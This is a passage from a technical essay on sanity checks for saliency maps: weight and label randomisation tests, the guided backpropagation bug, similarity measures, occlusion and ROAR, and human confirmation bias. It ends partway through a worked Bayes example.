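The measures did not always match these conclusions. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least in Inception v3, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This is probably because SSIM compares windows 5 pixels wide, and a Grad-CAM map is so smooth that a window of that size contains almost no pattern. A high SSIM is therefore stronger evidence of insensitivity for a detailed map than for a blurry one.

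### Maps that keep their shape but lose their signs

Some methods passed or failed depending on whether the comparison included signs. One multiplies the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel. Another, integrated gradients, averages the gradients of many images between a blank picture and the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. In the example Adebayo and colleagues show, a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable in both methods' maps after they randomised several blocks of the network. SSIM, HOG correlation and rank correlation without signs remained high, but rank correlation with signs dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

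A row of four pixels shows how this can happen.

| Pixel value | 0 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the trained network | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient in the random network | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | −2 | 12 | −20 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | −1 | 4 | 40 |

Rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pixels and d is the difference between a pixel's positions in the two orders. It is 0 for the two gradients, so their pixel orders are uncorrelated. After multiplication by the input, the absolute scores are 0, 2, 12 and 20 in one network and 0, 1, 4 and 40 in the other. These put the pixels in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1 when signs are ignored. It is −0.2 when signs are included.

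When pixel values are multiplied by gradients, the pixel values determine which products are large because they vary much more than the gradients do. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors instead of gradients, and the input's structure dominated the results. The effect is strongest for images such as MNIST digits, whose background pixels are zero and therefore get a score of zero in any network.

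Gradient times input does depend on the later layers, but mainly in the signs of its scores. Researchers often display only the size of each score, which removes the part of the map that changed. Someone looking at such a picture could not tell a trained network from a damaged one, although their scores are quite different. Unlike guided backpropagation, this method passes back the correct derivative, but it then multiplies the derivative by the input, which makes the map resemble the photograph.

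### Training on shuffled labels

The label test compares two trained networks, so it does not rely on a random network, which nobody would use. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that one picture of a three might be labelled "seven" and another "one". They trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. Then they drew maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels.

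The 95 per cent threshold ensures that the second network has learned something. The shape of a digit does not predict its shuffled label, so the network can reach this accuracy only by memorising individual images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. A method that explains how a classifier connects shapes with labels should give different maps for the two networks, because only one of them has learned such a connection.

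Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations were the same as those from a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the explanations could not have shown anything about how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

They ran the test with the small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The gradient map changed substantially, and so did SmoothGrad, its average over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM's highlights became more disconnected. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs changed but the digit remained clearly visible.

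Guided maps changed too, but they still highlighted parts of the image that a person would find plausible. For a picture of a zero, the map from the network trained on shuffled labels gave positive scores to most of the digit. Anyone who saw this map would probably take it as an explanation of how the network recognised a zero, even though the network cannot recognise zeros.

It makes sense that guided maps changed in this test, because every layer of the second network learned from different labels, including the early layers, whose filters affect the map. But two networks trained on the true labels from different random starting weights would also have somewhat different filters. Comparing the maps from two such networks would show how much of the change comes from the labels.

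### The bug and the corrected result

Nie and colleagues had already published guided backpropagation maps from partly randomised versions of VGG-16, and those maps changed when an early layer was random. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) then tried to reproduce the claim that the maps do not depend on the weights at all, and could not. They wanted to use guided backpropagation to compare networks with different weights, which would be pointless if the weights made no difference.

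They studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small alterations designed to fool it. They drew guided maps for versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with random weights, with ordinary training and with adversarial training. The maps looked very different. Those from both trained networks showed the main object, but the adversarially trained network did not respond to fine textures such as a dog's hair or the pattern of an insect's wing.

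Itazuri and colleagues judged the maps by eye, but they also tested the networks without maps, on a version of ImageNet that keeps the outlines in each photograph and replaces the textures. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 11.1 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 6.9 per cent for the ordinary one, although it did worse on normal photographs. This fits the idea that the adversarially trained network relied less on texture.

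Itazuri and colleagues accepted that guided maps do not distinguish between classes, but said this did not matter for their purpose. Their comparison cannot show which layers made the difference, because all the weights differed. The early layers are a likely cause. Visualisations of the first-layer filters showed smaller values in the adversarially trained network, which Itazuri and colleagues connected with its weaker response to faint edges and textures.

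Sixt and colleagues also obtained guided maps that differed from the published ones. They traced the difference to the bug that had kept the maps identical when early layers were randomized, which had also affected Guided Grad-CAM. In an erratum published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues withdrew the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to the weights.

In the corrected result, randomising the later layers still leaves the guided map almost unchanged, but randomising the early layers distorts it. When all the weights are random, the map still looks very similar to the input image.

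In the last part, the similarity is to the photograph, not the original map, as the theory of input recovery predicts. The trained network's map lacks some of the background, so the two maps can differ in many places and still look like pictures of the same bird.

According to the erratum, the paper's overall findings remain unchanged. This is true of the warning against judging maps by eye and of the result for later layers. But the original abstract's statement that some methods are independent of both the data and the model's parameters no longer holds, at least for guided backpropagation.

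The correction also casts doubt on a striking picture in the original paper. Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and replaced all its weights with random ones. The guided maps before and after looked almost identical. Since this comparison included the early layers, the bug may have affected it, and it should not count as evidence until someone reruns it.

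### Seven methods that fail and one that passes

Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the weight test. Sixt and colleagues extended the test to most of the other modified backpropagation methods, using 200 ImageNet photographs for each network. They randomised the weights of VGG-16 from the last layer to the first and measured the SSIM between each new map and the original.

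Randomising only the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of every score in the maps from Deep Taylor Decomposition and from LRP with the z⁺ rule. Both methods start the backward pass with the value of the logit, which a random last layer can change from positive to negative. The z⁺ rule multiplies this value only by non-negative numbers, so a negative logit makes every score negative without changing the pattern. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and used the higher SSIM.

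For one group of methods, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers had become random, while the maps of the other group changed. Among the modified methods, only DeepLIFT passed. Deep Taylor Decomposition, LRP with the usual settings, PatternAttribution, Excitation Backprop, DeconvNet, RectGrad and guided backpropagation all failed. Repeating the test on ResNet-50 produced the same two groups.

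They had also appeared when Sixt and colleagues left the weights unchanged and compared the maps for the true class and a random one. The two tests agree because each logit has its own row of weights in the last layer. Explaining another class replaces that row with another learned row, while randomising the last layer replaces it with a random one. A method that ignores these weights will fail both tests. The class test has the advantage of leaving the network intact, so damage to the network cannot explain an unchanged map.

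Sixt and colleagues used LRP with the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for a photograph of a cat and a dog. They scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1. The maps look identical. The absolute differences between them sum to 0.000371, which is about a tenth of one step on an ordinary grey scale with 256 levels.

This example comes from LRP. Selvaraju and colleagues had already found a similar pair of maps for guided backpropagation, with another cat and dog.

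A good result on one architecture does not guarantee a good result on another, as composite LRP shows. On VGG-16, the brightness of different areas of the map changed when the weights changed, but Sixt and colleagues found that composite LRP did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 averages each feature map over its 7×7 positions before its only dense layer. On the backward pass, every position therefore receives the same signal from that layer, and no part of the image becomes brighter than another for a particular class.

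### How researchers use the tests now

Researchers still use the weight test to check new methods and types of network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the choice of task can distort the results, but the procedure has hardly changed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascade to HiT, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. HiT's maps changed considerably when its weights were randomized.

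The size of the change again depended on the correlation measure. When the researchers randomised HiT's classification layer, rank correlation fell more steeply than Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and is therefore influenced more by large ones. The result would make sense if the few strongest patches kept their places while the order of the many weak ones changed.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) shows why other tests cannot replace this one. It compared explanation methods on VGG-16, partly by how well their highlights fell on the object. On that measure, guided backpropagation scored 0.632 with its map taken at an early layer of the network, compared with 0.551 for DeepLIFT at the pixels and 0.425 for random scores. The choice of layer gives guided backpropagation some advantage, but a method can still be very good at finding the object while ignoring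 the layers that classify it.

Zimmermann and Loho's own methods would be good candidates for the weight test. They split a trained network into two streams, g and h, with no negative weights, so that its output is g − h. Each ReLU, max(0, a − b), becomes max(a, b) − b. With a = 5 and b = 3, both expressions equal 2. SplitLRP then propagates relevance through the streams. Because their weights are non-negative, as in the z⁺ rule, the maps would probably change little when the later layers are random. The split preserves the network's output exactly, but a backward pass through one stream may not preserve the difference between the classes.

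By contrast, randomizing the network's weights should change which pixels SEAMS selects, because SEAMS uses the output of the whole network in every round of its search. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) proposes the method for finding the pixels that are sufficient for an output. SEAMS searches for a small mask over the image. It keeps the pixels inside the mask, replaces the others with blurred and distorted versions of the same image, and runs the network on the result. Over 2,000 rounds, it adjusts the mask to make it smaller while keeping the output close to the original.

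With a method like this, however, the mask might also change because the search started from a different point. A changed mask is informative only if the method produces the same mask when the network stays the same. Trędowicz and colleagues report that their masks are stable across random starting points, which is the kind of control the weight test needs here.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations themselves as well as the finished maps. It treats the backward pass as a set of routes from the output to the pixels, each with its own share of the total. The Hellinger distance measures how much two such sets of shares, p and q, differ:

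H = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)).

It is 0 if every route has the same share in both networks and 1 if they have no routes in common.

Relevance can follow very different paths through two networks and still produce the same map. Suppose each network has two input pixels and two hidden units, A and B.

| Route | Share in the trained network | Share in the random network |
|---|---|---|
| Through A to the first pixel | 0.4 | 0.1 |
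| Through B to the first pixel | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Through A to the second pixel | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Through B to the second pixel | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each pixel receives 0.5 in both networks, so the maps are identical. The sum in the formula is 4 × √0.04 = 0.8, which gives a distance of √0.2, or about 0.45.

In the paper's experiments with cascading randomisation, the distance also separated trained from randomised networks even where their maps remained similar. The backward calculation can therefore contain information about the weights that is lost when the routes are added up at the pixels. This does not make the map more informative, because the map shows only the totals. A distance above zero is also easy to obtain, because almost any change to the weights will alter some of the shares.

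Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to explanations of language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers, or another language model, then try to name each feature from the passages of text that activate it. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automated procedure rated their features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random model still receives real text, and the same word produces related activity each time, so some features can correspond to words even though the model has learned nothing. The features of trained and random models may still be quite different, but a good interpretability score alone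 is not evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

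## Does an unchanged map prove the explanation unfaithful?

Guided maps hardly change when researchers replace a network's later layers with random ones. The conclusion that such a map does not explain the network's prediction takes several steps:

1. If the computation behind a prediction changes, a faithful explanation of the prediction changes too.
2. Random weights in the later layers change that computation.
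3. The similarity measure detects the relevant changes in the explanation.
4. The guided map hardly changes.
5. Therefore the guided map does not faithfully explain the prediction.

Hardly anyone disputes that the map stays nearly the same when only later layers are randomised. Even the test's main critics, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that guided backpropagation did badly when they randomised three networks from the top down. LRP did badly too. At least four of the paper's six authors had helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but readers can check their theorems and experiments.

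### Different models with the same explanation

Two models can compute different things and still depend on the same part of an image. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld illustrate this with handwritten digits. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so a random network that responds to its input at all will probably respond to the digit. A map that highlights the digit could therefore be correct for both a trained network and a random one.

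Yona and Greenfeld describe the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison. It determines what the trained model learns, and it also determines which images researchers use to compare the maps. To control for it, they average the difference between the maps over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a model trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map for a random model. The last factor is the probability that the image comes from task t. Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained model should rely on a part of the image that a random model would not single out.

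| Images | What the network had to decide | Guided map of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted | Whether part of the digit was missing | Clearly different from the random network's map |
| Digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added | Either the digit or the added shape, in two separate networks | Highlighted the digit or the shape, depending on the task |
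| Two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon | The class of the photograph from the first of two groups | Highlighted only the espresso |

Guided backpropagation's maps for the pairs of photographs highlighted both pictures, whether the network was random or had learned to classify ordinary photographs but not pairs. By this standard, guided backpropagation passed as well as the gradient did.

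These results confirm that guided maps depend on training, but they are weak evidence about the later layers, because the comparison changed the whole network at once. Training on pairs could teach the convolutional layers to stop responding to baboons. The baboon would then disappear from the map, as the background of an ordinary photograph does. A map for "banana" on the same pair would be a better test. If guided backpropagation does not depend on the class, that map should show the espresso again.

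Averaging over tasks also makes the test easier to pass, because a method whose maps never change on ordinary digits can still have a nonzero average if they change on the altered task. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, and suggest that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Their objection to the first step is sound and limits what anyone can conclude from a single task, but it does not show that guided maps explain classes.

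### What random layers leave unchanged

Binder and colleagues argue that random later layers change a network less than one might expect. They write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

where φ is the lower part, which keeps its learned weights, and g is the upper part, which receives random ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map should give this pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation.

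Binder and colleagues demonstrated this with LRP on a VGG-16 by randomizing the layers above the twelfth. Both before and after randomization, the maps gave little relevance to a lake, skin and grass, and the outlines of a fish and of fingers stood out. The lake and the grass were already faint when they explained the total activity of layer 12 without using the upper layers.

ResNets provide another reason for similarity. Their skip connections carry a layer's input past its weights and add it to the result. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits for a photograph remained clearly correlated with the original ones. Near a given image, they approximate such a network as

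f̂(x; θ) = A(x; θ) + B(x),

where θ stands for the random weights and B(x) for the part that bypasses them. A faithful explanation has to keep the part that belongs to B.

The last reason applies to any ReLU network. Suppose every activation in one group is at least K times as large as every activation in another, and a unit in the next layer combines them with random Gaussian weights. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

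(1/π) · arctan(√(n_S/n_L) / K),

where n_S and n_L are the numbers of small and large activations. With K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3 per cent. With nine small activations for every large one, it is about 9 per cent. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore probably still matter after randomisation.

These arguments explain why the maps would be somewhat similar, but not why they would be nearly identical. If the lower layers ignore half of the image, two maps can agree on that half and have an average SSIM of about 0.5 even if they have nothing in common on the other half. An SSIM close to 1 means the other half has hardly changed either. VGG-16's guided maps also stay almost the same, even though it has no skip connections. In a ResNet, top-down randomisation starts with the dense layer that produces the logits, and no skip connection bypasses that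 layer.

The argument about large activations also concerns only the size of a contribution, not its sign. Suppose two units with activations of 10 and 1 have weights of 2 and 1 for a logit, so they contribute 20 and 1. With random weights of −1 and 0.5, they contribute −10 and 0.5. The first unit still has the larger effect, but it now lowers the logit. A faithful explanation would show this reversal. Guided backpropagation blocks the first unit's now-negative signal, and in a large network the remaining positive signals can produce much the same picture.

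Zheng and colleagues cite their experiment with strongly and weakly active units as evidence against this account too. High in the network, both sets of units gave nearly the same map, so large activations cannot be the only reason the map is stable.

Signs matter for other methods as well. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that integrated gradients, which had appeared to fail the cascading test when the signs of the scores were ignored, pass it when the comparison keeps them. The signs are informative because they show whether a pixel raises or lowers the logit. Guided backpropagation can't be defended this way because its backward ReLUs delete that information.

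Binder and colleagues propose limiting the test to pixels that the lower layers respond to and excluding whatever passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that these corrections are hard to define formally or would have to be adapted to each architecture. The corrections would make the test fairer, but someone would still have to show that the guided backpropagation map changes enough in the part that remains.

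### When the similarity score misleads

SSIM compares two maps, A and B, in small windows. In each window it calculates

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ stands for a map's average in the window, σ² for its variance and σ_AB for the covariance of the two maps. The constants C₁ and C₂ are small numbers that keep the fractions stable. For two maps with the same average and a variance of 0.04 each, and with C₂ = 0.0009, the result depends only on the covariance:

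| Relation between the maps | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Partly similar | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.01 |

A method that filled every map with new random numbers would have a covariance close to zero, so it would look extremely sensitive to the model without ever using it. Binder and colleagues prove that no method with a non-negative covariance can do better than such noise. In their supplement, they prove the same for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between rescaled maps. This difference is 2 for unrelated maps that average zero, and the maps of the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in their experiments.

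A low similarity score therefore cannot distinguish a good explanation from noise. This weakens the case for the gradient, whose maps are noisy, and rules out ranking methods by their scores. But it does not defend guided backpropagation, because noise makes maps less alike and so cannot explain why guided backpropagation's maps stay the same. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects an explanation. In their 2022 abstract, they wrote of the test's "inadequacy" for ranking methods. In the milder abstract of their 2023 conference version, they warned that researchers can overinterpret the test if they treat it as a primary criterion.

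High similarity can mislead too. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, describes a small vision transformer for medical images that produces its own map of the evidence in each patch. He compared these maps for 28 images before and after randomising all the weights. The patches were ranked very differently afterwards. The rank correlation was −0.163, and only 10.9 per cent of the highest-scored tenth of patches were the same, when chance alone would give about 10 per cent. Yet the average cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests almost no change.

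Two maps can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the patches in opposite orders, when their values are all positive and close together. For example, a map with the values 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 and a map with the same values in reverse order have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but a rank correlation of −1. Most of the similarity comes from the average brightness, which doesn't show which patch matters more.

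A single high SSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a method ignores the model. Angelakis did not test guided backpropagation, whose maps have fine detail and both positive and negative values, so uniform brightness is unlikely to explain its results. Still, it would help to measure the overlap between the highest-scored pixels alongside SSIM.

Researchers also need to know how similar two maps would be for other reasons. Hedström and colleagues have proposed repairs to the test, including sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, follow their 2024 paper in comparing the results with control conditions. GNN-VIEW is a tool for inspecting models that forecast weather and oceans, and its developers made four comparisons:

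| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Trained model's map with a random model's map | How much the map depends on the learned weights |
| Maps from two random models | How alike maps are when neither model has learned anything |
| Trained model's map with the input | How much the trained model's map resembles its input |
| Random model's map with the input | How much of this resemblance occurs without training |

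For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, maps from different random models resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's map. The maps showed almost no spatial correlation with the input, but the ranking of the weather variables by total score did correlate with their ranking by size. The developers used Pearson correlation because the maps' many near-zero scores would have inflated a rank correlation. Angelakis found rank correlation more informative, so the right measure depends on what the maps look like.

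Lucatelli and colleagues tested only integrated gradients and gradient times input. The same comparisons would be useful for guided backpropagation because the theory of input recovery predicts the result of each. Maps from two random networks should closely resemble each other and the photograph, while the trained network's map should resemble all three less because it lacks part of the background. These comparisons would distinguish input recovery from other reasons a map might stay the same.

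### Hiding the highest-scored pixels

Guided backpropagation does well in occlusion tests, which hide the pixels the method scores highest and measure the effect on the model's output. Binder and colleagues found the 30 square regions of each photograph with the highest average pixel scores, replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the model's output score fell. The regions were 8 or 15 pixels wide. Thirty of the larger ones cover about 13 per cent of a 224×224-pixel photograph if they do not overlap.

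On average over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the score substantially more than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients did. The networks tested were ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. The LRP versions also outperformed the gradient-based methods on photographs from MSCOCO, which often show several objects.

This is evidence that guided maps find regions that matter to the output, but much weaker evidence that they explain the chosen class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring it will lower the score of the correct class whether or not the map has anything to do with that class. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, hiding the pixels highlighted by a single map could lower both logits, because the map may cover parts of both animals. A test of class explanations would have to check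 whether hiding the pixels highlighted by the map for "cat" lowers the cat's logit more than the dog's.

Zheng and colleagues explain the good results similarly. High-scored pixels belong to patches that activate many units, so hiding them disrupts the decision. On this account, the scores need not be sensitive to the class.

Blurring may also favour guided backpropagation, because it removes edges and texture but barely changes a clear sky. Guided maps highlight edges, so most of the 30 replacements will remove visible detail. If a gradient map has speckle in the sky, some of the replacements will blur regions that look the same afterwards.

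Binder and colleagues did not compare these methods with a ranking that ignores the model, such as the output of an edge detector. If an edge detector did as well as guided backpropagation on photographs, the occlusion result would not be evidence of faithfulness. Lucatelli and colleagues included such a control in their deletion test. They removed inputs in order of attribution score, in an order based on the size of the input fields, and at random. Integrated gradients were better than input size at identifying the inputs that changed the forecast.

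### Training again without those pixels

Hiding pixels also creates images unlike any the model saw in training, so the model's score may fall because the image looks strange. To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The method replaces the highest-scored pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network from random weights on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the replaced pixels contained information not available elsewhere in the image, accuracy should fall even though the new network was trained on altered images.

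Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each proportion of removed pixels. Accuracy fell much further without retraining, which suggests that unfamiliar images cause much of the drop in an ordinary occlusion test. Under ROAR, guided backpropagation did worse than random selection, since removing the pixels it scored highest lowered accuracy less than removing the same number at random.

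Guided backpropagation also did poorly in later experiments on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Integrated gradients did equally badly, while Grad-CAM identified more useful regions. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Grad-CAM did much better than guided backpropagation, whose results were similar to RectGrad's.

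These results appear to contradict the occlusion test, but a retrained network can use clues that the original network never had. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels carry information. If a guided map traces the outline of a teapot and ROAR turns those pixels grey, the retrained network can learn to recognise the teapot by its grey outline. Randomly placed grey pixels don't reveal the shape. A method might therefore do worse than random because its maps look like the object.

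ROAR also measures retrained networks rather than the one the map is supposed to explain, so *GANMEX* (2020) describes it more as an indication of how well a method finds important features in a dataset. Suppose a photograph contains two equally good clues to the class and the original network uses only one. A faithful map would highlight that clue, but a network retrained without it could use the other and lose no accuracy.

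Neither test settles whether guided maps are faithful. Guided backpropagation gets a better score in the occlusion test for finding regions that matter to the output, and may get a worse one in ROAR for drawing recognisable outlines. Integrated gradients did badly in both tests, so neither shows that methods based on the true derivative find important pixels better than guided backpropagation does. The tests also don't measure whether a map contains reasons for one class rather than another.

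### Information used by the model

Zheng and colleagues defend the maps as pictures of the information a model uses, not as scores of each pixel's importance. This could explain why a map stays the same for different classes. A classifier calculates all its logits from the same features in a single forward pass, so we would not expect a picture of those features to change with the class.

They test this idea by feeding the map back into the network. After rescaling the map to the range of the original pixel values, they run the network on it and compare the contributions to the chosen logit in the last layer. Their score, which they call key information sufficiency, is

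S = 1 − Σᵢ|cᵢ* − cᵢ| / Σᵢ|cᵢ|,

where cᵢ is the contribution of feature i for the original image and cᵢ* is its contribution for the map. If the original contributions are 2, 1 and 1 and those for the map are 1, 1 and 1, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

They used guided backpropagation on a ResNet18 that classified 92.47 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The scores formed two groups, one above zero and one below. The network made fewer mistakes on images in the higher group, for which the map alone led to a similar decision. This correlation may help identify unreliable predictions.

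Zheng and colleagues also examined backdoor attacks, in which someone trains a network to give a particular answer whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. The guided maps highlighted the triggers in all four attacks they tested. The map was enough to produce a similar decision for the BadNet and Dynamic attacks, but not for InputAware and WaNet, whose triggers depend more on the rest of the image.

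However, the score does not show that a map has selected the right information. The complete photograph would get a perfect score of 1, because feeding it back changes nothing. By the recovery theorem, a random network's guided map is close to a copy of the photograph, so feeding that map into the trained network might also give a high score. Researchers would need to compare the trained network's map with the random network's map and with an edge drawing to find out how much it adds.

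The phrase "information used" is also too strong, because a patch visible in the map may not have affected the chosen logit, and a patch missing from the map may have lowered that logit. It would be more accurate to say that the map shows some of the information that reaches the later layers. That is a reasonable use for the map, but it does not explain why the network chose a class.

### Evidence from an intact network

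Binder and colleagues object that a network with random upper layers is implausible and has little to do with how people use trained models. This objection does not apply to the class test, which leaves the trained network intact. If the map is the same for "cat" and "dog", it cannot explain why the network chose one over the other.

Similar maps would be appropriate if two classes depended on the same pixels, as two breeds of cat might. But this is unlikely to explain near-identical maps for a correct class and a random one across 200 photographs. The true gradient also differs between the classes, so their logits respond differently to changes in the pixels. Even if much of that difference looks like speckle, it is part of the network's behaviour, and the guided map leaves it out.

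The recovery theorem also supports this conclusion. It covers only random weights, so it cannot prove on its own that a trained network's map is uninformative. But it provides a mechanism for the similar maps seen in the class test, which makes it less likely that they reflect a real similarity between the classes.

The backward ReLU is also a reason to doubt guided backpropagation's maps, regardless of any similarity score. In the two-pixel example, guided backpropagation deletes the opposing contributions that decided which class won, so a map without them cannot fully explain the decision.

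## Why people accept maps that match their expectations

Guided backpropagation's maps match human expectations because they copy the outlines in a photograph, and most test photographs have one main object. The rule that produces the maps makes no use of those expectations. Someone who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" can easily conclude that the network recognised the bird's shape, even if the map would be the same for another class.

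### Choosing methods by their pictures

Researchers can easily invent new rules for the backward pass, and they need some way to choose between them. Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2018 that visual appeal had often guided the development of attribution methods. They warned that judging maps by eye can favour methods whose maps look compelling but do not depend on the model. Smilkov and colleagues had judged maps by eye, and guided backpropagation gave the sharpest ones.

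Copying the bird from a photograph is one of the easiest ways to produce a clean map of it. A preference for clean maps therefore favours methods that copy the image, even though a copy doesn't show what the model computes. This can happen without anyone intending it, because researchers publish the methods with the best-looking maps and other researchers then use them.

People still rate maps by how convincing they look. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from three versions of a network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and smoothing inside the network. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also chose which of the three maps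 for the same image was easiest to understand.

All these maps were true gradients, so a cleaner map reflected a real difference between the networks. The students' ratings could not establish this because they measured how plausible the maps looked. The students might have rated a clean map just as highly if it came from a method that ignores the later layers.

### One object in the picture

Few people had noticed that these methods were insensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues say this is partly because MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet show only one class of object in each image. If a photograph contains a cat and nothing else of interest, a map that outlines the cat looks right. The map for "dog" would outline the cat too, but researchers usually draw a map only for the class that the network chose.

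Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of a cat and a dog to show that a method can produce nearly the same map for both animals. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses similar pictures in a user study with 200 participants from 21 countries and 50 images, each containing at least two different objects. Participants saw a map without the text prompt that had produced it and had to work out which target the map was for. They learned the correct answer only after submitting their own. If a method produced the same map for both objects, participants could only guess between them, however attractive the map was.

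Sixt and colleagues also suggest that class insensitivity may not matter much in some applications. Alzheimer's disease, for example, affects the whole brain, and patients' brain scans contain little conflicting evidence. Fine local detail can then be enough to predict the disease, so a map that shows such detail may look reasonable to a doctor for good reason. Users in these fields would have had few chances to notice the fault.

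### What the viewer adds

An attribution map marks pixels but doesn't show why they matter, so the viewer has to supply the reason. If the map highlights a person's eyes, for example, the network may have responded to their colour, their size or the distance between them.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a user study in clinical genetics, describes a case in which a network correctly identified Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, from a photograph of a face. Participants who saw explanations as well as the prediction improved more on this photograph than those who saw only the prediction. A medical expert thought the map had helped by emphasising the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome.

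The expert already knew this sign, and the map highlighted the part of the face where it appears. The network may have used the slant of the eyes, but the map would look much the same if the network had used the shape of the eyelids. The map could still have improved diagnosis by directing participants to a useful part of the face, but that would not show that the expert's account of the network was correct.

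In their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias when people interpret highlighted edges as the reason for a prediction. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. Most people recognise a bird partly by its outline, so they find it natural to suppose the network does too.

Maps that look wrong rarely make people doubt the method. Sixt and colleagues point out that it is easy to blame the network for an unreasonable explanation because nobody knows what the correct explanation would be. If the map for "bird" highlights a branch, the viewer may conclude that the network relies on branches, and if it highlights the bird, that the network works well. In both cases the viewer trusts the method, so its misleading maps can go unnoticed.

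### A cat recognised by its fur

Suppose a classifier recognises cats mainly by the texture of their fur. It looks for four features, each of which has a value of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not:

cat logit = 2 × cat outline + 6 × cat fur

elephant logit = 2 × elephant outline + 6 × elephant skin

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the cat's outline supplied only 2 of the 8 points in the cat logit. The guided backpropagation map shows that outline clearly, with only a trace of fur, so a viewer concludes that the classifier recognises the shape of a cat.

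| Image | Cat logit | Elephant logit | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 8 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat's outline filled with elephant skin | 2 | 6 | Elephant |
| Close-up of fur with no outline | 6 | 0 | Cat |

Looking at more maps of ordinary cats would not correct the mistake. Suppose the viewer is 80 per cent sure that the classifier relies on shape and thinks the only alternative is texture. If the map has a 95 per cent chance of outlining the cat in either case, Bayes' rule gives

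0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.8.

A viewer who was 80 per cent sure before seeing any such maps should still be 80 per cent sure after seeing a hundred, although most people would feel more confident by then.

Filling the cat's outline with elephant skin is a much better test, because the two theories predict different answers. Suppose the classifier would answer "elephant" with a probability of 0.1 if it relied on shape and 0.9 if it relied on texture. When it answers "elephant", the probability that it relies on shape falls to

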